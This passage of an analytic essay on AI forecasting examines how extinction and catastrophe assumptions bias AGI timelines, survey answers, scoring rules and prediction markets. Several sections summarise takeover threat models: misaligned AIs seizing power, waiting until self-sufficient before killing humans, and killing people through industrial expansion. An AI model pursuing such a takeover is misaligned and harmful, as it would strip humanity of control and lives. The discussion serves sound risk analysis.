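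How humanity dies also affects what the machines can do next. If a natural pandemic killed everyone in 2030, then even on Cotra's forecast there would be a good chance that the machines would run down. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have a strong reason to wait until it was self-sufficient, because otherwise, as Cotra says, it would destroy itself too. Lee's forecast gives AI less than a 10% chance of being self-sufficient by 2046, the Metaculus median for the last human death. These claims are compatible because the worlds where AI has killed everyone by then are disproportionately ones where it developed faster than Lee expects. But even in those worlds, AI might not be self-sufficient. It could miscalculate, or a person could use a much more limited system to cause a catastrophe that left nobody to maintain the machines.

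A forecast can change if AI progress continues after humans die out. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will have a certain capability by 2045, and again imagines 100 equally likely worlds. Humans are alive in 70 of them, and the capability exists in 35 of those. In the other 30, humans die out before the capability arrives. Machines continue the work in 20 of these and reach the capability by 2045 in 18. In the remaining 10, progress stops. The unconditional forecast is 53 out of 100, or 0.53. The survival-conditional forecast is 35 out of 70, or 0.5. A forecaster who assumed that all progress stops when humans die out would count only the 35 worlds and report 0.35.

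Anyone making an unconditional forecast has to form a view about what machines could do without people. Answering "no" for every extinction world amounts to a confident prediction that AI can't manage alone, even if it looks like a cautious default.

The objector can accept all of this too, and even that forecasts of self-sufficiency are useful now. Cotra wants people to watch for AIs taking steps towards self-sufficiency, which might give warning of an attempted takeover. But the warning helps people who are still alive and able to respond, which is where he thinks the value of information lies.

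### Extinction that comes late

AI could take control long before the last person dies, so there could still be people to use a forecast, contrary to what the objector assumes. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people a takeover would kill. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power without having traded for it, and he counts it as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years as a result. People who agreed to become digital copies of themselves would count as alive. On this definition, a takeover in 2035 could cause extinction in 2330, roughly ten generations later and thirty years too late for the Metaculus question.

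Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. He thinks AIs with no reason to spare humans would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people very slightly might accept that loss, and so might one that expected another party, such as an alien civilization, to reward it. He attributes about 15 of the 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, and most of the rest to the violence of the takeover itself and to AIs that actively want to kill people.

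Greenblatt calls his post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and other people expect a much quicker end for humanity. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about humans even a little. He thought that giving an AI any real concern for humans would require so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover.

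Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. He thinks industrial growth could kill people incidentally, without resistance, only if the AIs disempowered everyone almost instantly. If he is right, long declines are rare, but long periods of life under AI control may not be.

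People might also outlive their civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that evidence of a coming collapse is not evidence of extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill all the survivors. Even a population that could no longer reproduce would not yet be extinct. Civilization might recover after generations or centuries, and if it hasn't recovered by some date, that doesn't prove it never will.

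Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems make better decisions, until no institution could take the authority back. Humanity could be numerous and prosperous throughout.

Each of these outcomes leaves different people with different uses for a forecast. After a collapse, nobody may be running AI systems, which would make a forecast of next year's benchmark scores worthless. But survivors who rebuilt would badly want to know which systems had failed and which tests had given warning, so old safety results might be some of their most valuable records.

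Disempowered people would have more immediate questions. Lee thinks that AI might be able to run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace human bodies, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. He guesses that the AI would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. As long as the AI needed their labour, they would have something to bargain with. They could use a forecast of when robots will be able to do the remaining jobs to work out how long they had to strike a deal.

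Even in a doomed world, people's choices could affect how long they live. Someone can therefore ignore such worlds when making decisions only if they care about whether humanity survives and not about when people die. Most people care about both. A policy that delayed extinction by ten years for eight billion people would add 80 billion years of life without saving humanity. Comparing that policy with another would require a forecast of how quickly AI will develop in the doomed worlds.

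The timing of extinction would matter most to people born near the end. The philosopher Hanage argues that extinction is bad mainly for the final generations, so different generations have different reasons to avoid it. A couple deciding whether to have children would want to know whether extinction was likely in twenty years or in two hundred, even if they could do nothing about it.

Delayed extinction is therefore a real answer to the objector, but its strength depends on what people under AI control could learn and do. AIs that held all the power could conceal their benchmark results, and people who saw the results might not be free to act on them. Greenblatt also doubts that his estimates should change much of what people do today, because humanity would lose most of its future in a takeover whether or not everyone died. Someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers has roughly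 the same reason to do so at a 10% chance of extinction as at 90%. His estimates matter more to someone deciding how to prepare for life after a takeover.

### Whether what comes afterwards matters

Living people can use forecasts about the time after their deaths. Someone writing a will, for example, wants to know what her grandchildren are likely to need. If what happens after human extinction matters morally and people can influence it now, forecasts about extinction worlds can help them in the same way.

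Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction matters if the future continues without us, and the first difficulty is deciding who counts as human. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) describes a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of people and psychologically much like us. Many would not regard this as the extinction they fear. Someone who wants to conserve humanity because it already exists and is valuable will probably insist on successors that resemble us. Someone who cares more about which values govern the future might accept very strange descendants if they became strange for good reasons. But on this second view, handing the future to a species that replaced us by force would be a frightening gamble.

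Mogensen asks about the value of human survival, but he counts every being that matters morally, human or not. A man-made pandemic that killed all humans would probably spare most animals, for example, and their lives could still go well or badly. Digital minds could matter much more. They would be easy to copy and might have experiences quite unlike ours, so some philosophers think they could make the future extremely good or extremely bad. Others find this too speculative to take seriously. An AI might not even have to be conscious to count, since Mogensen told Zershaaneh Qureshi and Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration.

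A few writers think that replacing humanity with AI could be an improvement. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Derek Shiller goes furthest. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if we can create artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Other philosophers welcome extinction for different reasons, such as the suffering that humans experience or inflict on animals. Mogensen takes these arguments seriously but concludes that we should stay committed to humanity's survival.

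Shiller assumes that people could choose what kinds of creatures replaced them. An AI that took over by force might have no experiences at all, or terrible ones. Its ability to run factories for centuries would make a valuable future without humans possible, but wouldn't be evidence that the AI had good experiences or that the future would be valuable.

People use the word "doom" both for human extinction and for the loss of a good long-run future, which obscures much of this disagreement. In an essay copied on the Longterm Wiki, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that two distinctions often cause confusion about his views. One is between dying and having a bad future, since he thinks there is a good chance that AI systems take over without killing everyone. The other is between dying now and dying later.

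The confusion carries over to any forecast that excludes "doom". Suppose someone thinks AI will take over in 40 of 100 worlds and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. A forecast "assuming no doom" leaves out 10 worlds if doom means extinction, but 40 if it means losing control of the future, including 30 where people are still alive.

The value of what follows extinction can also reverse a decision. The comparison between plans A and B earlier set the value of extinction at 0. If v is instead the value of whatever exists after extinction, the expected values become

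Plan A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4v = 54 + 0.4v

Plan B: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7v = 30 + 0.7v

Plan A is better if v is below 80, and plan B is better if v is above 80. Someone who thinks that machines will leave behind an empty or miserable world should therefore prefer plan A. Someone as optimistic about artificial successors as Shiller might prefer the plan that is more likely to kill everyone, which most people will take as a reason to doubt the optimism. The government can't choose between the plans without a view of what extinction worlds contain.

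That view affects the choice here because the plans lead to extinction in different numbers of worlds. In the 40 worlds where humanity goes extinct under both plans, v cancels out, as the objector would expect. But it stops cancelling if people can change what the machines will be like. Suppose the government could fund research to raise v by 10 in those 40 worlds, perhaps by making AIs less likely to suffer. The research would be worth 4 in expectation even if it saved nobody, and the government would need forecasts about AI after human extinction to decide whether to pay for it.

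## Taking the catastrophe out of the model, and what each choice does to timelines

Besides choosing whether to count extinction worlds, a forecaster can change the set of possible futures by assuming that a particular catastrophe can't happen, then estimating when AGI would arrive. Scott Garrabrant argued for this in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, which he wrote to make readers "cringe" at a question he often heard: by what date is there a 50% chance of AGI, conditional on no other collapse of civilization first?

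Most people answer as if the other collapses were impossible. He thought this was also the more useful answer, because it lets two people compare their views on AI without having to agree about nuclear war. But some people answer the question literally, and they get an earlier date.

### Alice's two dates

In Garrabrant's example, a forecaster called Alice worries about only two events, AGI and nuclear war. If nuclear war were impossible, she thinks AGI would arrive within 100 years. If AGI were impossible, she thinks a nuclear war would cause extinction within 100 years. In both cases every date in that period is equally likely, and the two dates are independent. Whichever event happens first changes the world so much that it prevents the other.

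Suppose someone asks Alice about year 50. AGI and war are each equally likely to be dated to the first or the second half of the century, so 80 equally likely worlds divide into 20 for each of the four combinations. In the 20 worlds where both dates fall early, AGI comes first in ten and war comes first in ten. By year 50, AGI has arrived in 30 worlds, war has killed everyone in another 30, and neither has happened in the remaining 20. Alice can give four different answers.

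| What Alice reports | Worlds counted | AGI by year 50 | Year when the probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over all worlds | 80 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 100 |
| Probability if people are alive on the date in question | 50 | 30/50 = 0.6 | 42 |
| Probability if war never comes before AGI | 40 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 29 |
| Probability in a model without war | 80 | 40/80 = 0.5 | 50 |

The middle two rows are both conditional forecasts with different conditions. People are still alive at year 50 in the 20 worlds where nothing has happened yet. War will come first in ten of those worlds, and Garrabrant's question excludes them as well.

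To get the whole distribution for his question, measure time as a fraction t of the century. If AGI's date is t, it arrives before war only if war's date is later, which has probability 1 − t. Worlds with a late AGI date are therefore less likely to survive the condition. It removes nine in ten of the worlds where AGI would have come in year 90, but only one in ten of those where it would have come in year 10. Rescaling so that the total is one gives

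density of the AGI date, given that AGI comes first = 2(1 − t)

probability of AGI by t, given that AGI comes first = 1 − (1 − t)²

Setting the second expression to one half gives t = 1 − 1/√2, so the median is about 29 years. Garrabrant's post gives the median as 33 years, but that is the mean, one third of the century. The correction slightly helps his case, since it widens the gap between the literal answer and the 50 years he wanted Alice to give.

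### Drawing the future again

Garrabrant proposed a procedure that turns Alice's beliefs about what will really happen into the answer he wanted:

1. Draw a future at random. If AGI comes first in it, keep it.
2. If war comes first, note the year, and draw a replacement from the futures in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has happened by that year.
3. If war comes first in the replacement too, note the new year and draw again in the same way, until a future ends in AGI.

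Suppose the first draw has a war in year 40. The replacement must be a future that was still uneventful in year 40, so AGI can arrive only between then and year 100. Conditioning also discards the future with the war, but it allows any replacement in which AGI comes first, so a future with a war in year 40 can be replaced by one where AGI arrived in year 10.

The procedure gives 50 years because it never changes AGI's chances in any given year. Ignoring war, Alice's chance of AGI in the next year, if it hasn't arrived yet, is 1% at the start, 2% in year 50 and 10% in year 90. These chances make AGI equally likely to arrive at any date in the century. If a war happens in year 40, the procedure just restarts from year 40 with the same chances.

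A commenter suggested reaching the same result by weighting each future. This works if the weight is one divided by the probability of *no* war before AGI. For example, only one in five of the worlds with an AGI date in year 80 gets that far without a war, so each world that does counts five times. The commenter wrote to divide by the probability of a war before AGI, which would put nearly all the weight on AGI arriving immediately.

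Another commenter doubted that this would change survey results much, since most respondents are probably leaving out the catastrophe already. A third expected mixed answers unless the question told people to ignore other disasters, because some would forget about them while more pedantic respondents would adjust for them. If both commenters are right, the instruction would mainly change the answers of the pedantic respondents, so that everyone answers the same question.

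The comments also include a more awkward example, in which someone expects the first landing on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but thinks a disaster might delay it. Suppose the disaster has a 40% chance. The average date is then 54 years away if the disaster causes a ten-year delay, 70 if it causes a 50-year delay, and 90 if it causes a 100-year delay. At some point the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, and a forecast that assumes no catastrophes excludes it. If that happens just past the 100-year delay, making the disaster slightly worse moves the expected landing from 90 years away to 50.

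Taking the catastrophe out of the model produces the same jump, although the commenter offered the example as another illustration of Garrabrant's point. The jump comes from removing disasters only when they pass some threshold of severity. A forecaster can avoid it by removing a whole type of event, such as every nuclear war however small, or by leaving them all in.

### When war and AGI share causes

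Alice's two dates are independent, which simplifies the arithmetic but is hard to believe. One commenter suggested that climate change contributed to drought and civil war in Syria, which drew in the United States and Russia and raised the risk of nuclear war. Military conflict also speeds up progress in computing. The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and early users ran nuclear weapons calculations on it. A decade of international tension might therefore bring both dates forward.

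Progress towards AGI could also cause the war. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025, runs tabletop exercises in which players act out the following years. Most end with superintelligence, but sometimes China invades Taiwan, and in a few cases the conflict becomes a third world war. The exercises depend on what the players and organisers think is plausible, so they are weak evidence of how likely such a war is. But they illustrate how war could be most likely just when AGI is close.

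Statisticians meet the same problem in medicine, where they call it competing risks. A cancer patient who dies of a heart attack leaves no record of when the cancer would have killed her. *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* (Lindqvist, 2022) explains that the researcher observes only the time of the first event and its cause.

*Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* describes two quantities that researchers can compute from these pairs. The cumulative incidence is the probability that an event has happened by a certain time, allowing for the chance that another event happens instead. In Alice's forecast, the cumulative incidence of AGI at year 50 is 30/80. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which an event happens among those who have not yet had any of the events, which for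 Alice rises from 1% a year at the start to 2% in year 50. Garrabrant's procedure builds a new timeline from the AGI hazard alone.

In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that no amount of this data can show whether the causes depend on each other. For any two linked dates, some pair of independent dates would produce exactly the same record of which event came first and when.

The effect on Alice's forecast can be large. To find the forecast without war, she has to decide how many of the 30 worlds where war came first by year 50 would otherwise have had AGI by then. If the dates are independent, 10 would have, and the forecast is 40/80, or 0.5. If wars break out when one country is about to build AGI, nearly all 30 would have, and the forecast is close to 60/80, or 0.75. If wars instead happen mostly in worlds where research has stalled, perhaps none would have, and the forecast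 is 30/80, or 0.375. Garrabrant's procedure would give 0.5 in all three cases, because it uses only the record of which event came first, and when, and that record could be identical in all three.

Another commenter made essentially the same objection without the statistics. The commenter argued that if the processes leading to AGI and to nuclear war affect each other, it isn't clear what the procedure measures, and it would be simpler to ask Alice what she would predict with war removed from her model. This seems right. Besides a record of past outcomes, Alice has beliefs about what causes what, and she can use those beliefs to judge what would have happened without a war.

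She still has to decide how much to remove. If she removes the nuclear exchange but keeps the arms race that led to it, governments will keep spending heavily on AI. If she removes the arms race too, they will spend less, and AGI may come later. "Assume no nuclear war" could mean either, so a forecast that removes a catastrophe needs a sentence about what stays in the model.

### When AGI causes the extinction

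In Alice's example, conditioning on survival makes AGI look closer, because war can prevent AGI only if it happens first. If AGI causes the extinction, conditioning on survival makes AGI look further away. Early AGI leaves more time for everyone to die, so the worlds where humanity survives are disproportionately those where AGI hasn't arrived.

Let F be the probability of AGI by some date, and let d be the probability that humans are extinct by that date if AGI has arrived. Assume again that nothing else can cause extinction. AGI has arrived and people are alive in a share F(1 − d) of worlds. People are alive in a share 1 − dF of worlds, with or without AGI. Dividing the first by the second gives

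P(AGI by the date | humans alive) = F(1 − d) / (1 − dF)

This formula gives the 0.43 in the first worked example. The result is below F unless AGI is harmless or certain to arrive. The formula is simpler in odds, where conditioning on survival multiplies the odds of AGI by 1 − d. For example, if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which is a probability of one third.

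| Probability of extinction given AGI (d) | F = 0.2 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.8 | F = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The top two rows are probably closest to the views of most AI researchers. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, puts the median answer at about 5%. These answers only approximate d, because they include outcomes other than extinction and have no deadline. For someone with views like these, leaving out the extinction worlds changes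 the forecast by no more than about three percentage points, but the change is far larger for the people most likely to suggest leaving them out.

The shift also moves the median later. The survival-conditional probability reaches 50% when F reaches 1/(2 − d). Suppose Alice stops worrying about war but starts worrying that AGI will kill everyone soon after it arrives. Her median over all worlds is 50 years. Her median over worlds with survivors is 53 years if d is 0.1, 67 years if d is 0.5 and 91 years if d is 0.9.

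Survival-conditional answers for different dates can't be joined into a timeline, because each date has its own set of surviving worlds. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 in 30 of 100 worlds and always kills everyone five years later, while in the other 70 it doesn't arrive until after 2040. At the end of 2032 everyone is still alive, and the probability that AGI has arrived is 0.3. At the end of 2036 only the 70 worlds without AGI still have people, so the probability is 0. A true timeline can't fall like this, because an AI that has arrived by 2032 has also arrived by 2036. A timeline for the surviving worlds has to use a single survival date, such as 2100, throughout.

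Taking the extinction out of the model avoids all this. If AGI arrives in 60 of 100 worlds and kills everyone in 30 of them, making it harmless still leaves 60 worlds in which it arrives. So when a catastrophe can only follow AGI, removing it gives the same forecast of AGI's arrival as the unconditional one. But if a less general AI killed everyone before AGI arrived and progress stopped, that would affect the forecast in the same way as Alice's nuclear war.

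If a forecaster worries about both kinds of catastrophe, the two shifts partly cancel. Of the 80 worlds in the earlier example, AGI arrives by year 50 in 30, war comes first in 30, and neither has happened in 20. If AGI has killed everyone in a third of the worlds where it arrived, 20 worlds have AGI and survivors, and another 20 have survivors without AGI. The survival-conditional probability of AGI is then 0.5, the same as Alice would report in a model with neither danger. It would be above 0.5 if AGI were less likely to be fatal, and below 0.5 if AGI were more likely to be.

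Removing the danger from AI may also change the timeline, because the same danger that could cause extinction may lead people to slow AI down. If AI had never seemed dangerous, fewer people would have pressed governments for a pause, and AGI might have arrived sooner. The forecast stays at F only if the forecaster removes the deaths but assumes that people still fear extinction.

### What published timelines assume

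*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey of AI researchers, appears to offer a real example of these differences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 people for it in the autumn of 2023. The 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task came from a group who had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. In a separate question, 774 people estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That question did not mention disruption, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

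The two milestones sound almost the same, but their dates are 69 years apart. Only the first group had to ignore wars and other disasters. Disasters that delay research would push the second date back, but they would have to be extremely likely to explain the whole gap.

The survey's other results allow a rough check. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. They gave only a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037. If the two milestones are really the same event, and disruption is independent of AI progress, then to explain the gap disruption would have to prevent at least two-thirds of the cases in which AI would otherwise reach the milestone by 2037. Respondents would therefore have to see at least a two-thirds chance of a disaster within 14 years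 that was bad enough to halt AI research, and an even higher chance if disasters only delayed the research for a few years. Very few people hold such a view, and the respondents' fairly low estimates of extinction risk give no reason to think that they did.

Several other things could explain the gap. Only the group asked about occupations had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought machines would be among the last to do. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away. Respondents might also have pictured more physical work when they read about occupations, or predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. The survey team says it doesn't know what explains the gap, which was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

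Small changes of wording certainly changed the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. On the question about tasks, this alone moved the date given a 50% probability from 34 years away to 17, though both versions made the same assumption about disruption. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the difference between 2047 and 2116 to the definition of AGI, a claim that also goes beyond the evidence. To measure the effect of the assumption about disruption, a survey would have to give it to a random half of the respondents and keep everything else the same.

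The 2023 edition of the survey still appears to be the latest with published results. Its forecasts are three years old, and much has changed in AI since then. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 edition "should be out soon", but AI Impacts had not listed any on its blog by the end of October.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI, published in spring 2026, is 2050, but it excludes every world in which the institute's panel doesn't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 20% chance of no agreement could come from a world war, a permanent ban or AGI being very hard to build, and the headline numbers don't separate these causes. The institute's definition also requires the AI to be commercially available, so if a government let a company build AGI but not sell it, the panel would have grounds for answering "no".

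The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. Since December, both had moved their medians more than a year earlier, mostly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

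Until the middle of 2026 it was unclear which futures these numbers covered. The group's supplementary material implied that the forecasters were allowing for government intervention and other non-technical delays. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admitted that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had been assuming no such delays. They decided to make all their forecasts from then on "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

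In Garrabrant's terms, this is probably a forecast with slowdowns *removed*, despite the word "conditional". The group's model simulates computing power, human labour and research progress, and the forecasters now assume that no government steps in. Conditioning on the absence of a slowdown would mean looking only at futures where governments happen to leave AI alone. The timeline would come out later if, in many of those futures, governments stayed out because AI progress was disappointing, and earlier if in many of them AI advanced too quickly for governments to react.

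The update gives one example of a slowdown, government intervention. It doesn't specify whether the assumption also excludes a war over Taiwan that destroyed the factories making most advanced chips. Such a war would keep AI from advancing as fast as is technically feasible, but a reader might instead see it as changing what is feasible.

Earlier adjustments to the group's forecasts also had little to do with catastrophes. In December 2025, Lifland moved his model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI companies might run short of useful training data. In the mid-2026 update, a third forecaster cut the model's probability for the start of 2030 from 70% to 60%, largely because of technical obstacles and unknown gaps in the model. Even with these adjustments, the results are not forecasts over all possible worlds.

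The group has a good reason to publish a forecast without slowdowns, since it also designs policies for slowing AI down. Its revised model can estimate the effect of limiting the computing power available for AI development, and that requires knowing how fast AI would progress without the limits. But someone planning a career needs to include the slowdowns. If the technical forecast gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by some date, and she thinks a pause or a war would prevent it in 30% of those worlds, her own probability should be 35%.

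## Scores, bets and market prices when nobody is left to settle them

A forecaster can have a reason to report a probability other than the one she believes. Tournaments award points and prizes, and prediction markets pay out, after a question settles. If everyone is dead by then, the accuracy of her forecast makes no difference to her, so her rewards depend only on the worlds with survivors, even when the question is supposed to cover all worlds.

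### What a score rewards

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and low scores are good. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe honest best guesses as the surest way to keep such a score low. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. Her expected penalty is

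p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report can't change the last term, so she does best by making the first term zero, which means reporting p.

Now suppose that extinction prevents any scoring. Let a be the probability that the event happens and people are alive when the question settles, and let b be the probability that it doesn't happen and people are alive. Her expected penalty is now

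a(1 − r)² + br²

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2(a + b)r − 2a, which is zero when r = a / (a + b), the probability of the event given survival. Giving her a fixed score in the extinction worlds wouldn't help, because a score that doesn't depend on her report can't affect which report is best.

In the first worked example, AGI arrived by the end of 2035 in 60 of 100 worlds, and everyone was dead by then in 30 of those 60. So a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, which makes the best report 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, although the forecaster believes the probability is 0.6.

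| Report | Expected penalty over all worlds | Expected penalty if only survivors keep score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| 0.43 | 0.269 | 0.171 |

The result is worse when the question is about extinction itself. Nobody survives extinction, so a is zero and the expected penalty is br², which is smallest at r = 0. Anyone who sees any chance of survival therefore gets the best expected score by reporting that extinction is impossible, however likely they think it is.

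A tournament can partly avoid the problem by settling questions early. In the worked example, AGI always arrives before it kills anyone, so a site that settled the question on the day of arrival would score all 60 worlds with AGI as well as the 40 without it, and 0.6 would again be the best report. This works for questions about capabilities, as long as somebody has time to check them, but no site can do it for questions about extinction.

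On Metaculus, will_aldred's question asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. A forecaster who wanted only points should answer zero. The combined forecast was still 2% in late October 2025, so at least some forecasters were not playing purely for points. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who seems to have been speaking for Metaculus, wrote that nobody bets money on the site and that it encourages people to give their true beliefs on questions where extinction biases the incentives. The scoring rule, however, still favors an answer of zero.

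### What a cancelled contract is worth

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Suppose that extinction cancels a contract and the buyer gets her money back. She pays a price of p. She breaks even when

p = P(event and survival) + P(extinction) × p

Collecting the terms in p gives

p = P(event and survival) / P(survival) = P(event | survival)

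The break-even price is therefore the same survival-conditional probability that minimises her Brier score. By Bayes' theorem it also equals

P(event) × [1 − P(extinction | event)] / [1 − P(extinction)]

This version shows that the contract is worth more than the event's probability if the event is associated with a lower risk of extinction, and less if it is associated with a higher risk.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a fair die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels all bets. The contract wins on three of the five rolls that count, so it is worth 60 cents, although the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is only 50%. If other traders overlook the cancellation rule and sell at 51 cents, the buyer makes 7.5 cents per contract on average. Once they notice the rule, the price rises to 60 cents, and an outsider who reads it as a probability will overestimate the chance of a 4, 5 or 6.

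Adding a 10% chance that the bet is cancelled for a reason unrelated to the roll doesn't change the price. The contract now wins with probability 0.45 and goes uncancelled with probability 0.75, so its price is still 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. Likewise, fear of extinction moves prices only if traders think extinction is more likely on one side of the bet than on the other.

War over Taiwan is one candidate, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and an invasion would probably delay AGI. Take a contract on China invading by the end of 2025, worth 9 cents before any adjustment. Suppose a trader had given AGI a 15% chance of arriving by then, or 1% if China invaded, and a 20% chance of killing everyone before the year ended if it did arrive. She would have put the risk of extinction at 3% overall and 0.2% given an invasion. Dividing the chance of survival given an invasion by the overall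 chance of survival gives an adjustment of 0.998/0.97, or about 1.03, which raises the contract's value to about 9.26 cents.

The adjustment is worth only a quarter of a cent because most contracts on the big markets settle within a year or so, and few people think extinction is likely that soon. If the risk before settlement rose to 30% or 40%, the trader would be dividing by 0.7 or 0.6, and the adjustment could be large. She would still have to work out whether to adjust up or down. A war over Taiwan might lower the risk of extinction by delaying AGI, or raise it by turning nuclear. A new AI safety law might be a sign that the government is cautious, or that it is frightened by how fast AI companies are racing.

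The formula also works only if extinction comes before settlement. Imagine a button that launches every nuclear weapon three weeks after the president presses it, with a 50% chance that he presses it this year and a 10% chance that the launch kills everyone. The formula gives a price of about 47 cents for a contract that pays $1 if he presses it this year. But the market would settle as soon as he pressed it, and the winners would have three weeks to spend their money, so the contract is worth 50 cents.

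The refund assumption is the least realistic part of the model, because extinction doesn't return anyone's stake. Taken literally, the model implies that a trader would rather die before settlement than live and lose the bet.

Without a refund, the price she will pay depends on what she would otherwise have done with the money. If she would have left it in the bank until 2036, it would have been useless to her in the extinction worlds, so she still breaks even at the survival-conditional probability. The same is true if she borrows the stake and repays it after settlement, ignoring interest. But if she would have spent the money today, dying means losing the stake. In the AGI example, she would then pay at most 30 cents for a contract that pays if AGI arrives and at most 40 cents for one that pays if it doesn't. Two such people with identical beliefs would both refuse to trade the first contract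 at any price between 30 and 60 cents, and a market full of them might have no meaningful price.

A market on human extinction may have nobody left to settle it. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the creator of *Will humanity go extinct* said the question should resolve "yes" if no humans are alive, but couldn't promise that anyone would be able to resolve it. One suggested exception was a world where everyone had been uploaded to computers and could still collect. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, thinks that prices on such markets behave more like opinion polls, because people who bet on extinction can't collect if they're right, and people who bet against it can earn better returns elsewhere than by waiting until 2040.

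### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on the end of the world with someone who expects it. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world still exists.

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan would win even if AI took over but left some people alive there. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir, but only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

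Caplan made a second bet in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. He paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He considers this a much better deal than the first because his money doubles in under four years. He also thinks pessimists should take the opposite view, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

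Both bets are also loans. The first doubles the money over 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan described it as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. The second doubles the money in four years, a return of about 19% a year. The economist Scott Sumner, one of Caplan's readers, asked how this differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either.

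Comparing the bets with a loan shows what they can reveal. Suppose the pessimist could borrow elsewhere at a real interest rate i for n years, and that extinction would cancel either debt. Someone certain of survival would take the bet only if it were cheaper than the loan. Suppose instead that she is deciding whether to take the money and spend it now, and that she values a dollar today as much as (1 + i)ⁿ dollars in n years. She gains if her probability of extinction is above 1 − (1 + i)ⁿ/2.

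| Real rate at which she discounts the future | Minimum probability, 13-year bet | Minimum probability, 4-year bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

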